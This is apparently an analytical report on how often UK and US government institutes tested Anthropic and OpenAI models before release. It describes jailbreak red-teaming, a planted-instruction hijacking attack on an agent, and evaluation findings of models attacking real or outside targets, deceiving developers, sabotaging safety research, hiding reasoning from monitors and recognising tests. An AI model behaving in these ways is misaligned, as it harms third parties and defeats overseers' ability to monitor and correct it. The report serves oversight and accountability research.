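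Repeated government testing can show whether safeguards are improving. A member of the red team needed ten minutes to find a universal jailbreak for biological misuse in one model, using a publicly known weakness. In another model, released six months later, finding one took over seven hours and required a new technique. The institute saw much less progress in some other developers' models and for requests outside biology.

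None of this helps identify which models the institute tested before release. It deliberately left out model and company names, and most of its charts show only the best score to date. The dates on the charts are also unreliable for this purpose, because they show when a model first came out, but the institute tested later checkpoints of some pre-2025 models. The institute also acknowledged that it often cannot fine-tune the models it tests, so it may underestimate what they can do.

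The UK government's publicity was vaguer still. Its *Frontier AI Trends report factsheet* (2025) describes testing "before and after deployment". *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, the press release of the same day, describes fixing weaknesses before systems "are widely used", which could include fixing them a week after launch.

### The British cyber evaluations of 2026

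In April 2026 the UK institute resumed publishing results under a model's name. Anthropic had just announced Claude Mythos Preview and restricted it to selected partners because it feared the model would help people attack computer networks. According to The New York Times, the institute was the only government body outside the United States with access for safety testing, and it released its findings six days after the announcement.

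The institute reported steady progress on isolated hacking challenges and much larger gains on simulated attacks with many steps. One of these is a 32-step attack on a simulated corporate network, which would take a skilled human about 20 hours. In its evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.5, published around the end of April, the institute called the model one of the strongest it had tested on cyber tasks and the second to complete one of its simulated attacks from start to finish.

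The institute probably tested Mythos Preview before its release, which the wide count dates to the day partners got the model. Starting on announcement day and publishing such demanding work six days later would have been very fast, since even a first round of automated tests takes the institute one to two weeks, including the write-up. But this is an inference from the timetable. Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Security Institute Advocates Security Best Practices After Mythos Test* covers the findings as a response to a model that Anthropic had already launched, and the publication date alone would fit either order of events. For GPT-5.5, the institute's summary names the model but doesn't say when testing began. The institute's two publications prove that a government tested each model, but they don't establish whether it did so before release.

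The simulations were also easier than real attacks in one important way. AppSec Adventures' *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* (2026), a blog's summary of the findings, notes that the target networks had no active defenders, no defensive software and no penalty for setting off an alarm. A model that succeeds there may still fail against a well-protected company. But Mythos Preview's performance was still improving when the testers reached their limit of 100 million tokens (the small chunks of text that a model reads and writes), so testing with a higher limit might have found more.

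Results now go out of date quickly. In November 2025 the institute estimated that the length of hacking task a model could complete was doubling every eight months. By February 2026 it had cut the estimate to 4.7 months, and Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then "substantially exceeded" even that faster trend, according to The Decoder's *Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack simulations*. The institute did not yet know whether this was a new trend or a single jump. Either way, governments can learn less about a new model from tests of last year's than they used to, which strengthens the case for testing each new release.

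In August 2026 the UK institute disclosed that AI agents in one of its cyber evaluations had taken sustained action against real people and organisations. It paused its highest-risk cyber evaluations, restricted the agents' internet access and began monitoring tests while they ran. UK AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026), dated 1 October, announced that most evaluation work could resume that week. GPT-6 Astra and three new Claude models came out in September, probably without the highest-risk cyber tests unless the institute had run them on early versions before the pause. Other work continued. On 28 September, weeks after customers had started using Astra, the institute published simulations in which the model carried out unauthorised attacks through the software supply chain more often than earlier OpenAI models.

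### The halt to CAISI's public reports

On 9 June 2026 the Wall Street Journal reported, citing unnamed sources, that Trump administration officials, including national cyber director Sean Cairncross, had told CAISI to pause its public reports on AI models. Gizmodo's summary of the story, *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, says the pause was to last while agencies carried out an executive order on AI that the president had signed a week earlier. CAISI was expected to keep testing models and sharing its results within the government.

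The instruction came amid growing worry that people could use models such as Mythos for cyber-attacks or biological weapons. That is a serious reason to keep some details secret, and the British institute withholds its biology results on similar grounds, but it is a weaker reason to stop publishing altogether, since confirming that a test took place reveals no methods. The halt also followed a dispute over who should do the testing. According to the Journal's sources, some officials thought the order gave a new group the work that CAISI was already doing. OpenAI had called for a stronger CAISI the week before.

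Ted Budd, a Republican senator from North Carolina, objected on 30 June in a letter to Cairncross and to Michael Kratsios, who heads the White House science office. *Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier AI Models* (Office of Senator Ted Budd, 2026) includes the letter's text. Budd accepted that the National Security Agency should have a leading role in assessing cyber risks. But he argued that open findings help outside researchers and companies, including those deciding whether a Chinese model is safe to use, and that the agency and CAISI could work together. He asked the White House to let CAISI publish "to the extent possible".

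CAISI finished an assessment of GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, on 8 July and published it despite the halt. Later that month, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) covered a model from another Chinese company, Moonshot. Both developers had already released their models, so these reports add no pre-release tests. They do suggest that officials were more willing to publish findings about Chinese models than about American ones.

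The halt removes one of the two ways an American test can be confirmed. After June 2026, outsiders will usually learn that CAISI tested an American model only if the developer says so. The wide count includes at least 25 releases between July and early December 2026. Even if CAISI had tested all of them, its work would add nothing to the lower bound unless it or the developers disclosed the tests. A fall in the confirmed share after June is therefore weak evidence that governments were testing less.

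## System cards from Anthropic, release by release

CAISI's reports on American models have halted, so much of the remaining evidence comes from developers' system cards. Anthropic publishes one with each major model. Of its 20 releases in the wide count, 9 have a confirmed government test, the latest in July 2026.

In the table below, a dash means no confirmed test. The entries for Fable 5 and its successors include the matching Mythos versions. "Alignment" tests examine whether a model behaves as its developer intended.

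| Release | Date | UK institute | CAISI | Subject of tests | Basis for the grade | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 | 4 Mar 2024 | – | – | – | no statement | No public evidence |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 20 Jun 2024 | yes | received results | not specified | "pre-deployment testing of a near-final model" | Confirmed |
| 3.5 Sonnet update | 22 Oct 2024 | yes | yes | capability, safeguards | "joint pre-deployment evaluation" | Confirmed |
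| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 24 Feb 2025 | yes | yes | capability | both institutes named in the card | Confirmed |
| Claude 4 | 22 May 2025 | yes | yes | capability | both institutes named in the card | Confirmed |
| Opus 4.1 | 5 Aug 2025 | timing unclear | – | alignment | UK results published in November | No public evidence |
| Sonnet 4.5 | 29 Sep 2025 | yes | – | alignment | UK institute named in the card | Confirmed |
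| Opus 4.5 | 24 Nov 2025 | yes | – | alignment | "a pre-release snapshot" | Confirmed |
| Opus 4.6 | 5 Feb 2026 | yes | – | alignment | "External testing from the UK AI Security Institute" | Confirmed |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 17 Feb 2026 | – | – | – | no statement | No public evidence |
| Mythos Preview | 7 Apr 2026 | probably | – | capability, alignment | "our audits of other recent models" | Reported |
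| Opus 4.7 | 16 Apr 2026 | probably | – | alignment | the same words | Reported |
| Opus 4.8 | 28 May 2026 | probably | – | alignment | the same words | Reported |
| Fable 5 | 9 Jun 2026 | yes | – | capability, safeguards, alignment | "given access to early checkpoints" | Confirmed |
| Sonnet 5 | 30 Jun 2026 | – | – | – | only "a number of external testers" | No public evidence |
| Opus 5 | 24 Jul 2026 | yes | – | capability, alignment | "a pre-release checkpoint" | Confirmed |
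| Fable 5.1 | 1 Sep 2026 | no, according to the press | possibly | – | "similar US organizations" | Reported |
| Opus 5.5 | 22 Sep 2026 | – | – | – | no statement | No public evidence |
| Sonnet 5.5 | 28 Sep 2026 | – | – | – | no statement | No public evidence |
| Fable 5.2 | 9 Nov 2026 | – | – | – | no statement | No public evidence |

### 2024 and 2025

Anthropic launched Claude 3 without announcing a government test. Three months later, it disclosed that the UK AI Safety Institute had tested a near-final version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet and shared the results with the US institute. MLex's *Anthropic shared latest AI model with UK AI safety institute* called this "a rare move".

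Anthropic didn't say how much access the testers had. The forum post *Claude 3.5 Sonnet* inferred that the access was "maximally shallow", since Anthropic would have mentioned anything better. The post noted that Google DeepMind had let outside groups turn down or switch off safety features. The inference is reasonable, but it assumes that a company always mentions a point in its favour.

The October 2024 update is still the best documented of Anthropic's releases, because US AISI and UK AISI published their own account of the joint test. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude 4, the only account is a short passage in each card, where Anthropic reports that both institutes tested the model for dangerous capabilities before deployment but gives none of their results. The Claude 4 passage is short even though the card runs to 120 pages, nearly three times the length of the one before, according to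 Willison in *System Card*.

Anthropic's cards began to cover the UK institute's alignment tests with Sonnet 4.5. The Opus 4.5 card has a section of about one page on these tests, and Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 4.6 has a section with the same heading. Neither heading includes a date, but Anthropic publishes its cards at launch, so the tests must have started before release.

### The detailed cards of mid-2026

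Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 has four sections on the UK institute's work, covering hacking ability, cyber safeguards, alignment, and how well people can monitor the model through its written reasoning. These sections fill eight or nine of the card's more than 300 pages. The institute wrote most of the text in them, and the model's name appears in square brackets, presumably where Anthropic replaced a code name.

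The institute ran the hacking tests on early checkpoints of Mythos 5. The model completed a simulated attack on a company network in 6 of 10 attempts, as often as Mythos Preview. In a similar simulation with basic defences, such as antivirus software on every machine, it reached step 21 of 23. No model the institute had tested had completed that simulation. Mythos 5 also failed to complete an attack on a simulated industrial control system, which Mythos Preview had done in 3 of 10 attempts.

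The institute had the final launch version for its safeguards testing. Within a few hours, its red team found a jailbreak that got Fable 5 to answer single questions about finding and exploiting software flaws. After about two more days, the testers could sometimes get the model to carry out several steps of an attack, but could not reliably get it to complete a long task. The institute called these "interim results from a compressed testing window" and was still testing when Anthropic released the model. The test counts as confirmed even though it was unfinished at release.

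Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, published six weeks later, is similarly detailed. Opus 5 completed the company-network attack in 8 of 10 attempts. On the defended version, it reached step 22, one step further than any earlier model, but completed fewer steps on average than Mythos 5.

Anthropic's summary ranked Opus 5 below Mythos 5 in cyber capabilities, mainly because Opus 5 was much worse at turning software flaws into working attacks. But the UK institute judged the two models "similarly capable" of attacking small, weakly defended company networks once inside. The system card would have lacked this finding if the institute had skipped Opus 5 because of its lower rank.

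The card also includes the institute's doubts about its own alignment tests. When asked to tell real usage from a synthetic copy, Opus 5 was right 95% of the time, compared with 72% for Opus 4.7. A model that can recognise a test might behave better during it, so the institute wrote that it could not be confident the good results would carry over to ordinary use.

The Opus 5 card is also the main evidence about three earlier models. Anthropic introduces the alignment results with "As in our audits of other recent models, we shared a pre-release snapshot". The institute compares Opus 5 with Mythos 5, Mythos Preview, Opus 4.8 and Opus 4.7, and says it reran its tests on the release versions of those older models, which suggests that its original tests used earlier versions. It therefore probably had access to Mythos Preview, Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 before launch, but this is an inference from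 a general statement. None of the four grades fits exactly, but "reported" is the closest.

Neither contents list has a section on tests by CAISI. Anthropic's *Voluntary commitments* lists CAISI, the UK institute and METR among the organisations that have evaluated its models, but this general list doesn't confirm that CAISI tested any particular release.

### The September card

Between June 2024 and July 2026, the coverage of government testing in Anthropic's system cards grew from a single sentence to pages of results with success rates and caveats. That trend ended with the *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, which has no section on government tests. The outside testers it names are METR and the private firms Trajectory Labs, 10a Labs and Gray Swan. *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1*, a review on the forum LessWrong, called Fable 5.1 the most capable public model at its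 release "by a healthy margin".

This card names both institutes only because they helped Gray Swan create a benchmark of attacks that hide instructions in emails, web pages and other material a model reads. Gray Swan ran the benchmark itself, so a search for the institutes' names would wrongly count this model as tested by a government.

ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* covers what the card left out. It relays a Financial Times story that Anthropic did not give the model to the UK institute "despite granting access to similar US organizations". The phrase suggests CAISI but could also mean METR, which is private. Fable 5.1 therefore gets the grade "reported", on weaker evidence than any other release with that grade.

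Anthropic's (2026) online summaries of its safety tests for Opus 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5 mention no government tests. These summaries are much shorter than the system cards, so the omission is weak evidence that no government tested the models.

### Were cheaper models passed over?

Anthropic released three Sonnet models in 2026, probably without government testing beforehand. No such test has been confirmed for any of them. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Sonnet 5 thanks "a number of external testers", but its table of contents lists no section on testing by a government. The Fable 5 card, published three weeks earlier, had four such sections.

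Anthropic also did less of its own testing on Sonnet 5. It limited its chemical and biological evaluations to automated tests because the model did not advance the capability frontier. It held no sessions with expert attackers and did not study how much the model helps people.

However, ITPro describes the Mythos 5.1 decision as "the first time" that the UK institute was left out of pre-release evaluations of Anthropic models. Taken literally, this would mean that the institute had tested Sonnet 5 and every other Anthropic model back to Claude 3. The journalist may well have had only the flagship models in mind, so the grades here remain unchanged.

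A lower-ranked model could still be tested. Opus 5 had a confirmed test, and Opus 4.8 probably had one, although Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 4.8 states that the model did not advance the capability frontier. Sonnet 4.5 was tested in 2025, when it was the most capable model Anthropic had released. The institute seems to have tested the larger models whether or not they were Anthropic's most capable at release, but the Sonnets only when they were.

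### The confirmed share by year

| Year | Wide count, confirmed | Wide count, with "reported" | Narrow count, confirmed | Narrow count, with "reported" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 2 of 3 (67%) | 2 of 3 (67%) | 2 of 3 (67%) | 2 of 3 (67%) |
| 2025 | 4 of 5 (80%) | 4 of 5 (80%) | 4 of 5 (80%) | 4 of 5 (80%) |
| 2026 | 3 of 12 (25%) | 7 of 12 (58%) | 2 of 5 (40%) | 4 of 5 (80%) |
| Total | 9 of 20 (45%) | 13 of 20 (65%) | 8 of 13 (62%) | 10 of 13 (77%) |

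The upper bound is 100% in every year because no Anthropic release meets the standard for "known untested". The US government may have tested even Fable 5.1.

The drop in 2026 occurred because Anthropic released more than twice as many models as in 2025, while the number of confirmed tests fell from four to three. Of the eight 2026 releases up to the end of July, three have a confirmed test and three more have a probable one. None of the four releases since then has a confirmed test, and only Fable 5.1 has a press report of one.

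The narrow share for 2026 is based on only five models, so reclassifying one model changes it a lot. Opus 5 scored slightly above Mythos 5 on Anthropic's version of the Epoch index, and Anthropic called Opus 5 "our previous frontier" in the Fable 5.1 card. The company also describes Opus 5.5 as "our new leading model". Adding only Opus 5 to the narrow count would raise the confirmed share to 3 of 6 (50%), while adding only Opus 5.5 would lower it to 2 of 6 (33%). Adding both would make it 3 of 7 (43%).

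### What a system card cannot show

Anthropic decides what goes into its system cards, so a government may have tested a model even if its card has no section on government testing. Anthropic describes some relevant work elsewhere, so a reader who checks only the cards could miss it. For example, *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* describes how government testers built an automated system that kept improving a weak jailbreak until it became an effective universal one. Anthropic used the results to improve its filters.

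The company may also lack permission to publish, as Anthropic admitted, unusually, in the Fable 5.1 card. It had an instance of Mythos 5 compare a draft of the alignment section with internal staff discussions, then printed the review. Mythos 5 noted that the draft covered two worrying observations "only in aggregate". Anthropic replied that outside partners had made both observations and that describing them required "third-party approval". It considered neither as serious as an incident the card did report, in which the model read files outside its test environment. Readers can't check that judgement. If a government tester asked for the same confidentiality, its work could go unmentioned too.

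A system card's summary may give a different impression from its detailed sections. In the Fable 5 summary, Anthropic wrote that breaking the model's cyber safeguards was "extremely difficult (though not impossible)". More than 60 pages later, it described a jailbreak that the British team had found within hours. Both statements can be true, since that jailbreak worked reliably only for single questions, and a public contest with roughly 100,000 attempts on similar safeguards had produced no universal jailbreak. But someone who read only the summary would not know how quickly the British team had made progress.

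Cards also change after publication. Anthropic revised the Fable 5 card on 11 June and again on 25 June. One of the later corrections changed the summary's description of alignment risk from "low" to "very low" to match the main text. Anyone basing a count on these documents should therefore record which version they used.

The Centre for AI Security and Safety at Simula, a Norwegian research institute, examined how far outsiders can check a system card. It compared the Fable 5 card with four earlier Anthropic cards and with cards from OpenAI and Google, but didn't test the models. According to its *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, outsiders can't reproduce several of the strongest benchmark results. Some depend on Anthropic's internal software or private scoring methods. Others need very large computing budgets or settings that Anthropic doesn't offer to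 customers.

Simula's researchers also objected to how Anthropic presented the UK institute's finding that Mythos 5 was about seven times as likely as older models to compromise safety research. They thought Anthropic had reported this quietly "beneath a reassuring headline", and called it the clearest case of the card presenting the model as better than the evidence showed.

The later Opus 5 card reports what happened when the institute reran its tests on the release versions. Mythos 5 continued to sabotage research in 13.6% of cases, compared with 1.7% for Mythos Preview and 0.8% for Opus 4.8. In the Fable 5 summary, Anthropic had called Mythos 5's behaviour "roughly comparable" to that of Opus 4.8.

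But Simula's explanation of the finding is misleading. In the test behind the 13.6% figure, the institute gives the model a record of a research task in which the model has supposedly already begun the sabotage, and measures how often it continues. This tendency is worrying, but narrower than actively working against attempts to evaluate its own behaviour, which is how Simula describes it.

Simula criticised Anthropic for no longer disclosing some details about test questions that had leaked into its training data, and for a safeguard that reduced performance on advanced tasks without notifying users. The second complaint probably concerns the restrictions on building rival AI models. By 11 June Anthropic had changed these restrictions to send blocked requests to an Opus model instead and notify users in its apps.

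Despite these objections, Simula found Anthropic more open than OpenAI and Google about leaked test data and how its models compare with competitors'. Simula saw similar declines in safety results in OpenAI's documentation for GPT-5.5, and concluded that the whole industry has a problem with safety reporting.

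## System cards from OpenAI, release by release

Five of OpenAI's 17 releases in the wide count have a confirmed government test, compared with nine of Anthropic's 20. All five were more capable than anything OpenAI had released before. The six releases that were no more capable than OpenAI's best earlier model have no confirmed tests.

In the table below, a dash means no confirmed test. Asterisks mark two entries outside the wide count: ChatGPT agent (a product built on an existing line of models) and gpt-oss (a pair of open-weight models). "Monitorability" tests assess how well people can follow what a model is doing, mainly by reading its written reasoning.

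| Release | Date | UK institute | CAISI | Subject of tests | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (no card at launch) | 13 May 2024 | – | – | – | No public evidence |
| o1-preview | 12 Sep 2024 | early access | early access | not specified | Reported |
| o1 | 5 Dec 2024 | yes | yes | capability | Confirmed |
| GPT-4.5 | 27 Feb 2025 | – | – | – | No public evidence |
| GPT-4.1 (no card) | 14 Apr 2025 | – | – | – | No public evidence |
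| o3 | 16 Apr 2025 | yes | yes | capability, safeguards | Confirmed |
| ChatGPT agent* | 17 Jul 2025 | yes | early access | safeguards, security | Confirmed |
| gpt-oss* | 5 Aug 2025 | – | – | – | No public evidence |
| GPT-5 | 7 Aug 2025 | yes | yes | capability, safeguards | Confirmed |
| GPT-5.1 (addendum to earlier card) | 12 Nov 2025 | – | – | – | No public evidence |
| GPT-5.2 (update to earlier card) | 11 Dec 2025 | – | – | – | No public evidence |
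| GPT-5.3 Codex | Feb 2026 | apparently | – | safeguards | Reported |
| GPT-5.4 | Mar 2026 | – | – | – | No public evidence |
| GPT-5.5 | Apr 2026 | probably | – | capability | Reported |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | summer 2026 | – | possibly | – | Reported |
| GPT-6 Astra | 3 Sep 2026 | yes | possibly | alignment, monitorability | Confirmed |
| GPT-6 Sol (appendix to earlier card) | 22 Sep 2026 | – | – | – | No public evidence |
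| GPT-6.1 Sol | autumn 2026 | – | – | – | No public evidence |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 17 Nov 2026 | yes | – | alignment | Confirmed |

### From GPT-4o to o3

OpenAI released GPT-4o without a system card and published one almost three months later. The outside evaluators it credited in the card, METR and Apollo Research, are both private organizations.

When OpenAI released o1-preview that September, it announced that it had given both institutes early access to a research version of the model. It described this as a first step towards a process for testing future models. This report grades o1-preview as "reported" because early access doesn't establish that the institutes tested it. Both institutes tested o1 before its release that December.

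OpenAI released GPT-4.1 on 14 April 2025 without a system card because, a spokesperson said, it wasn't a frontier model. Two days later it released o3 with a full card, in which it described giving both institutes early access to evaluate the model. The American institute examined hacking and biology, and the British one also covered chemistry and an early version of the safeguards. OpenAI had a fair case for treating the two models differently, since GPT-4.1 did not advance the company's frontier on Epoch's index either. But its decision not to count GPT-4.1 as a frontier model left outsiders without a card to check for a government test.

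### The summer of 2025

In May 2025, the UK institute began attacking the safeguards against biological misuse that OpenAI intended for two launches, ChatGPT agent in July and GPT-5 in August. ChatGPT agent could operate a web browser and a computer of its own. It was the first system OpenAI treated as "High" for biology and chemistry under its Preparedness Framework, the company's scheme for rating dangerous abilities. A model at that level might give a novice meaningful help in creating a known severe threat.

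OpenAI used several layers of safeguards. It trained the model to refuse dangerous requests. A fast classifier then picked out conversations about biology, and a slower reasoning model, the monitor, determined whether to block the answer. OpenAI could also ban accounts that repeatedly set off the monitor.

The UK institute's testers had prototypes of the safeguards, a "helpful only" model, OpenAI's internal content policy and the monitor's written reasoning. This let them see why an attack had failed, whereas an ordinary attacker sees only that an answer has been blocked. OpenAI also switched off individual layers so the testers could attack the others separately. The testers tried again after each fix. *OpenAI partners with US CAISI and UK AISI to strengthen AI* (2025), a summary of OpenAI's account, describes the work as rapid feedback that was not tied to a single launch.

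The testers sent OpenAI more than a dozen detailed reports. They found several ways past GPT-5's refusals, but the monitor flagged most of the resulting answers. One jailbreak got through every layer of safeguards, and OpenAI was still patching it when it published the GPT-5 card. The company argued in the card that anyone developing such an attack would have triggered many warnings and lost their account. This is more reassuring about a careless individual than about a group that spreads its attempts over many accounts. In response to the reports, OpenAI fixed faults in the product, retrained its classifiers and tightened enforcement.

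CAISI studied a different danger, that an outsider might take over someone else's agent. It got early access to ChatGPT agent in July, mainly to learn how the system was built, and attacked it after the launch. It found two new security flaws. The agent's other protections made these flaws hard to exploit by themselves, so CAISI combined them with a hijacking attack, in which the agent follows instructions that an attacker has planted in text it reads. The combined attack worked about half the time and could have let an attacker control the computer the agent was using and impersonate the user on any website where the user was logged in. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day.

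CAISI's most serious known finding therefore came from testing after release. Early access had helped because the testers already understood the system, but the public used a product with a vulnerability for a while. ChatGPT agent counts as confirmed only because of the British work on its safeguards.

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that compares AI companies' safety practices, lists tests of GPT-5 by both governments. CAISI and the UK institute each covered hacking, biology, chemistry and the model's safeguards. OpenAI gave its outside testers early checkpoints and the final launch candidates, and at least one tester had a version without safety training or filters. The longest continuous access any tester had was between two and three weeks.

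The Future of Life Institute reports that outside testing of GPT-5 finished only after OpenAI's own staff were using the model widely, so "before release" meant before customers had it. It also reports that outside evaluators worked under a confidentiality agreement. They needed approval to publish anything from the period before launch, unless they repeated their tests on the released model, and OpenAI had the final say on what went into the card. If similar terms apply to the government institutes, a card that doesn't mention them is weak evidence that they didn't test the model.

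Two days before GPT-5, OpenAI released gpt-oss. It had trained a copy to be as dangerous as possible in biology and hacking, and concluded that even this copy did not reach "High". No government test of gpt-oss has been confirmed. A test after release would have been much less useful than it was for ChatGPT agent, because OpenAI cannot patch copies that people have already downloaded.

### From GPT-5.3 Codex to GPT-5.6 Sol

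None of the four releases from February to summer 2026 has a confirmed test, but three of them were probably examined.

GPT-5.3 Codex was the first model OpenAI treated as "High" for cybersecurity, which required new safeguards. The UK institute apparently attacked those safeguards before launch. The institute's evaluation of GPT-5.5 appeared around the end of April, the same month the model came out. As with Claude Mythos Preview, the short gap suggests the institute had early access, so "reported" is the closest grade.

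In its system card, OpenAI described GPT-5.6 as a meaningful step up in hacking ability, but below "Critical", the highest level of the Preparedness Framework. The model is graded "reported" because its launch was restricted, and a government that limits a release has probably looked at the model first. This is weaker evidence than a named test, but moving GPT-5.6 Sol to "no public evidence" would not change the confirmed share.

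### GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) has two sections on the UK institute's work, one on alignment and one on monitorability. OpenAI revised the card three times in September, but the contents list of the version it published on release day already includes both sections, so the institute had the model before customers did.

The alignment test drew on real cases in which AI models had attacked open-source software projects. The institute gave Astra a difficult hacking exercise in which earlier attempts had failed and internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. Other AI models simulated everything Astra could reach, so nothing it did affected a real system. In 60 of 499 runs, Astra attacked targets outside the exercise. In some cases it invented identities to deceive developers, or made helpful contributions to a project first so that its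 malicious code would be accepted later. When the instructions ruled out using the internet more explicitly, Astra attacked outside targets in 2 of 500 runs.

OpenAI's own tests gave a better impression of Astra. One test set nearly impossible hacking problems and placed a tempting but forbidden shortcut next to them. GPT-5.6 Sol mounted a substantial attack on the shortcut 55.4% of the time, and Astra never did. OpenAI acknowledged that the test involved only two planted services and did not prove that Astra would respect every boundary, a caveat that the British results give good reason to take seriously.

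These results also have an important weakness, because Astra's reasoning often mentioned that the exercise might be simulated and sometimes correctly identified errors in the simulation. If Astra attacks only targets it has identified as fake, the results are much less alarming. The institute was still investigating this when OpenAI released the model. The institute also found no sabotage when Astra was helping with AI safety research.

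To assess monitorability, the institute tested whether Astra could solve maths problems without writing out any reasoning. Astra succeeded half the time on problems that would take a person 30.9 minutes, compared with 3.6 minutes for GPT-5.6 Sol, although some of the problems may have leaked into its training data. Astra also followed instructions about what to write in its reasoning 93% of the time, up from 48%. A model with both abilities could do more harm without leaving evidence in its written reasoning. The institute did not test whether Astra evades monitors, and it ran out of time for tests in which the model takes actions.

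It also found that up to 80% of the summaries of Astra's reasoning were missing during long simulated cyber-attacks. This directly affects government testing because the institute intended to use such summaries to watch models during its own cyber evaluations. It had paused some of those evaluations in August after its agents attacked real targets.

Astra is graded "confirmed", but the sections of its system card on British government testing cover behaviour and monitoring, not hacking ability. In its *Safety overview* (2026), OpenAI announced that Astra was its first model to reach "Critical" for cybersecurity, meaning that with the right tools, it can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step. Irregular, a private company, did the outside tests of hacking ability and found that Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges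 in attacking real software and hardware, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol. SecureBio, a non-profit, tested biology. Four private organisations that OpenAI did not name tried to break the safeguards.

The US government may have filled the gap. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, confirmed that the company had gone through the standard testing process with the government, which asked for no changes. In that remark he did not name the testing body, which was probably CAISI, or say what it tested or found.

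On 1 December, Britain's AISI published *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026). The institute ran both models, with their cyber safeguards switched off, on Zero Energy, a simulated company network. The designers had not planted a way in, so the models had to find a real weakness. Both solved the simulation, which AISI called its hardest to date. The results came out almost three months after GPT-6 Astra launched and two weeks after GPT-6.2 Astra did. The publication gives no testing dates, so it doesn't establish that either model had a government cyber test before release.

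GPT-6.2 Astra still counts as confirmed because OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), dated 17 November, the day of the launch, includes a section on the UK institute's alignment tests. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a review of the card, covers that section under the heading "Misaligned!"

### Does a test of one model cover its updates?

OpenAI often documents a new model by adding to an old card. It published addenda to the GPT-5 card for GPT-5-Codex in September 2025 and for GPT-5.1 that November. *Update to GPT-5 System Card* introduced GPT-5.2 in December and described the approach to safety as "largely the same" as for the two earlier models. That phrase refers to OpenAI's own safeguards, so it isn't evidence that the government tests of GPT-5 also apply to GPT-5.2. None of the three newer models has a confirmed government test of its own.

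The practice continued in 2026. On 22 September, OpenAI added an appendix to the Astra card for GPT-6 Sol and the smaller GPT-6 Luna. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026) covers a revision of both models 15 days later. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) introduced GPT-6.1 Terra on 26 October, and OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind-6 System Card Addendum* (2026) followed on 30 October for a model specialised in the life sciences. Rosalind is outside the wide count because it was built for one field, but biology is one of the fields government testers worry about most.

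Testing only the first model in such a series can make sense, because the institutes have limited staff and a second full test of nearly the same model would mostly repeat the first. Whether it does depends on what changed between the models.

Relying on GPT-5's tests is probably easiest to justify for GPT-5.1, which was no more capable than GPT-5 by the narrow count and had much the same safeguards. It is harder to justify for GPT-5.2, which was more capable. What the institutes learned about GPT-5's safeguards may well still apply, but they could not have discovered GPT-5.2's new capabilities by testing GPT-5.

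GPT-6 Sol is much weaker than Astra at hacking. On software flaws disclosed between June and August 2026, it succeeded at most 5.5% of the time, compared with 31.5% for Astra. A government that knew Astra's abilities would therefore have a rough upper limit for Sol's. But OpenAI gave Sol the safeguards it had used for GPT-5.6 instead of the stronger set it built for Astra. Sol itself was also easier to trick. In a test using known types of jailbreak, it refused 81.3% of the most severe biology requests, while Astra refused 98.2%.

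The two models also behaved differently. OpenAI tested each in a simulation with a message board full of improper instructions from other agents. In runs where the model found the board, Sol carried out the forbidden action 11% of the time and Astra never did. But Astra hid more of its reasoning when it knew someone was monitoring it, and Sol did not. The UK institute's sections of the Astra card cover behaviour and monitoring, and the models differ in both, so those results are a poor guide to Sol.

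SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) found no distinct jump in biological ability over earlier models. But with the outer layer of safeguards turned off, an early version of GPT-6.2 Astra rarely refused to help people evade the screening meant to stop them from obtaining dangerous genetic material. Its direct predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, had refused such requests under similar conditions, so anyone relying on the September test of that model would have missed the weakness. After SecureBio reported the problem, OpenAI supplied a new version that refused every time. The versions with full safeguards had refused throughout, so the public would still have had some protection.

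Risk can also change a lot between models with similar version numbers. According to Mowshowitz, GPT-6.2 Astra was OpenAI's first public model to reach "High" for AI self-improvement, the framework's category for models that can speed up AI research. OpenAI also found that it was better than GPT-6 Astra at evading some monitors.

OpenAI sometimes launches a new product on an existing model. On 29 September it launched "dots", agents that run continuously on GPT-6 Astra and handle a user's email and other accounts. OpenAI reran some of its alignment tests for them, because working for long periods on open-ended goals might change how the model behaves. The two flaws CAISI found in ChatGPT agent were in the system around the model, which supports the decision to retest.

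For these reasons, this report grades each release separately. Counting GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 as covered by the tests of GPT-5, and GPT-6 Sol as covered by those of GPT-6 Astra, would raise the number of tested releases from 5 of 17 (29%) to 8 (47%). Adding only GPT-5.1, the most defensible of the three, would raise it to 6 (35%).

### The confirmed share by year

| Year | Wide count, confirmed | Wide count, with "reported" | Narrow count, confirmed | Narrow count, with "reported" |
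|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 1 of 3 (33%) | 2 of 3 (67%) | 1 of 3 (33%) | 2 of 3 (67%) |
| 2025 | 2 of 6 (33%) | 2 of 6 (33%) | 2 of 3 (67%) | 2 of 3 (67%) |
| 2026 | 2 of 8 (25%) | 5 of 8 (63%) | 2 of 5 (40%) | 4 of 5 (80%) |
| Total | 5 of 17 (29%) | 9 of 17 (53%) | 5 of 11 (45%) | 8 of 11 (73%) |

As for Anthropic, the upper bound is 100% in every year.

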